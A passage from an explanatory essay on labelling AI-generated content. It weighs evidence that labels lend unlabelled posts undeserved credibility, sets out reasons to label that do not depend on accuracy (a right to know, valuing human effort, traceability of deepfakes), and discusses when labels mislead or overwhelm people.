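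Other evidence on unlabelled content is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. The research review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists work in which labels increased belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites fact-checking research in which posts without warnings gained credibility when other posts had them, even after researchers explained the labelling policy. But a fact-checker's warning is about truth, so its absence is a better reason to believe a post than the absence of an AI label. It is therefore plausible that unlabelled content gains undeserved credibility, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that labelled content loses credibility.

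If the effect is real, it matters most where labelling is inconsistent, because anyone who avoids a label would benefit from other people's honest labelling. Creators may also have a reason not to declare AI use, since *Drowning in AI Slop* cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled content.

### Reasons to label that do not depend on accuracy

Labels could be justified even if they never improved anyone's judgement of what is true. *European Commission published the final Code of Practice* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduces a press release in which Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argues that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read. On this view, people who mistakenly think they are talking to a person or looking at a real event have been wronged, even if they form no other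 false beliefs as a result.

People also care about origin for its own sake. In the experiment with short stories, participants thought a story labelled human-written had taken far longer to write than the same story labelled AI-written. Someone who buys a painting or reads a letter of condolence may value the effort behind it. Of the participants who saw labels in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not.

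Signed records also help with accountability. Like a lawyer's signature on a court filing, the signature on a picture's record identifies someone who vouches for the picture. Machine-readable marks can help a platform or an investigator trace a deepfake to the system that produced it, even if no one who saw it noticed a mark.

Not every label is useful. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta has warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people. A label that people misunderstand also does little to serve their right to know. If readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved, an editor who used AI only to tidy the wording misleads them by applying that label. A label such as "AI improved the wording" would be more informative and, judging by Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, would do little harm to the article's credibility.

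When a platform knows that a post is false, it can label the post as false. Altay and Gilardi recommend this for false AI-generated content, and in their first experiment the "false" label had about three and a half times the effect of the AI label.
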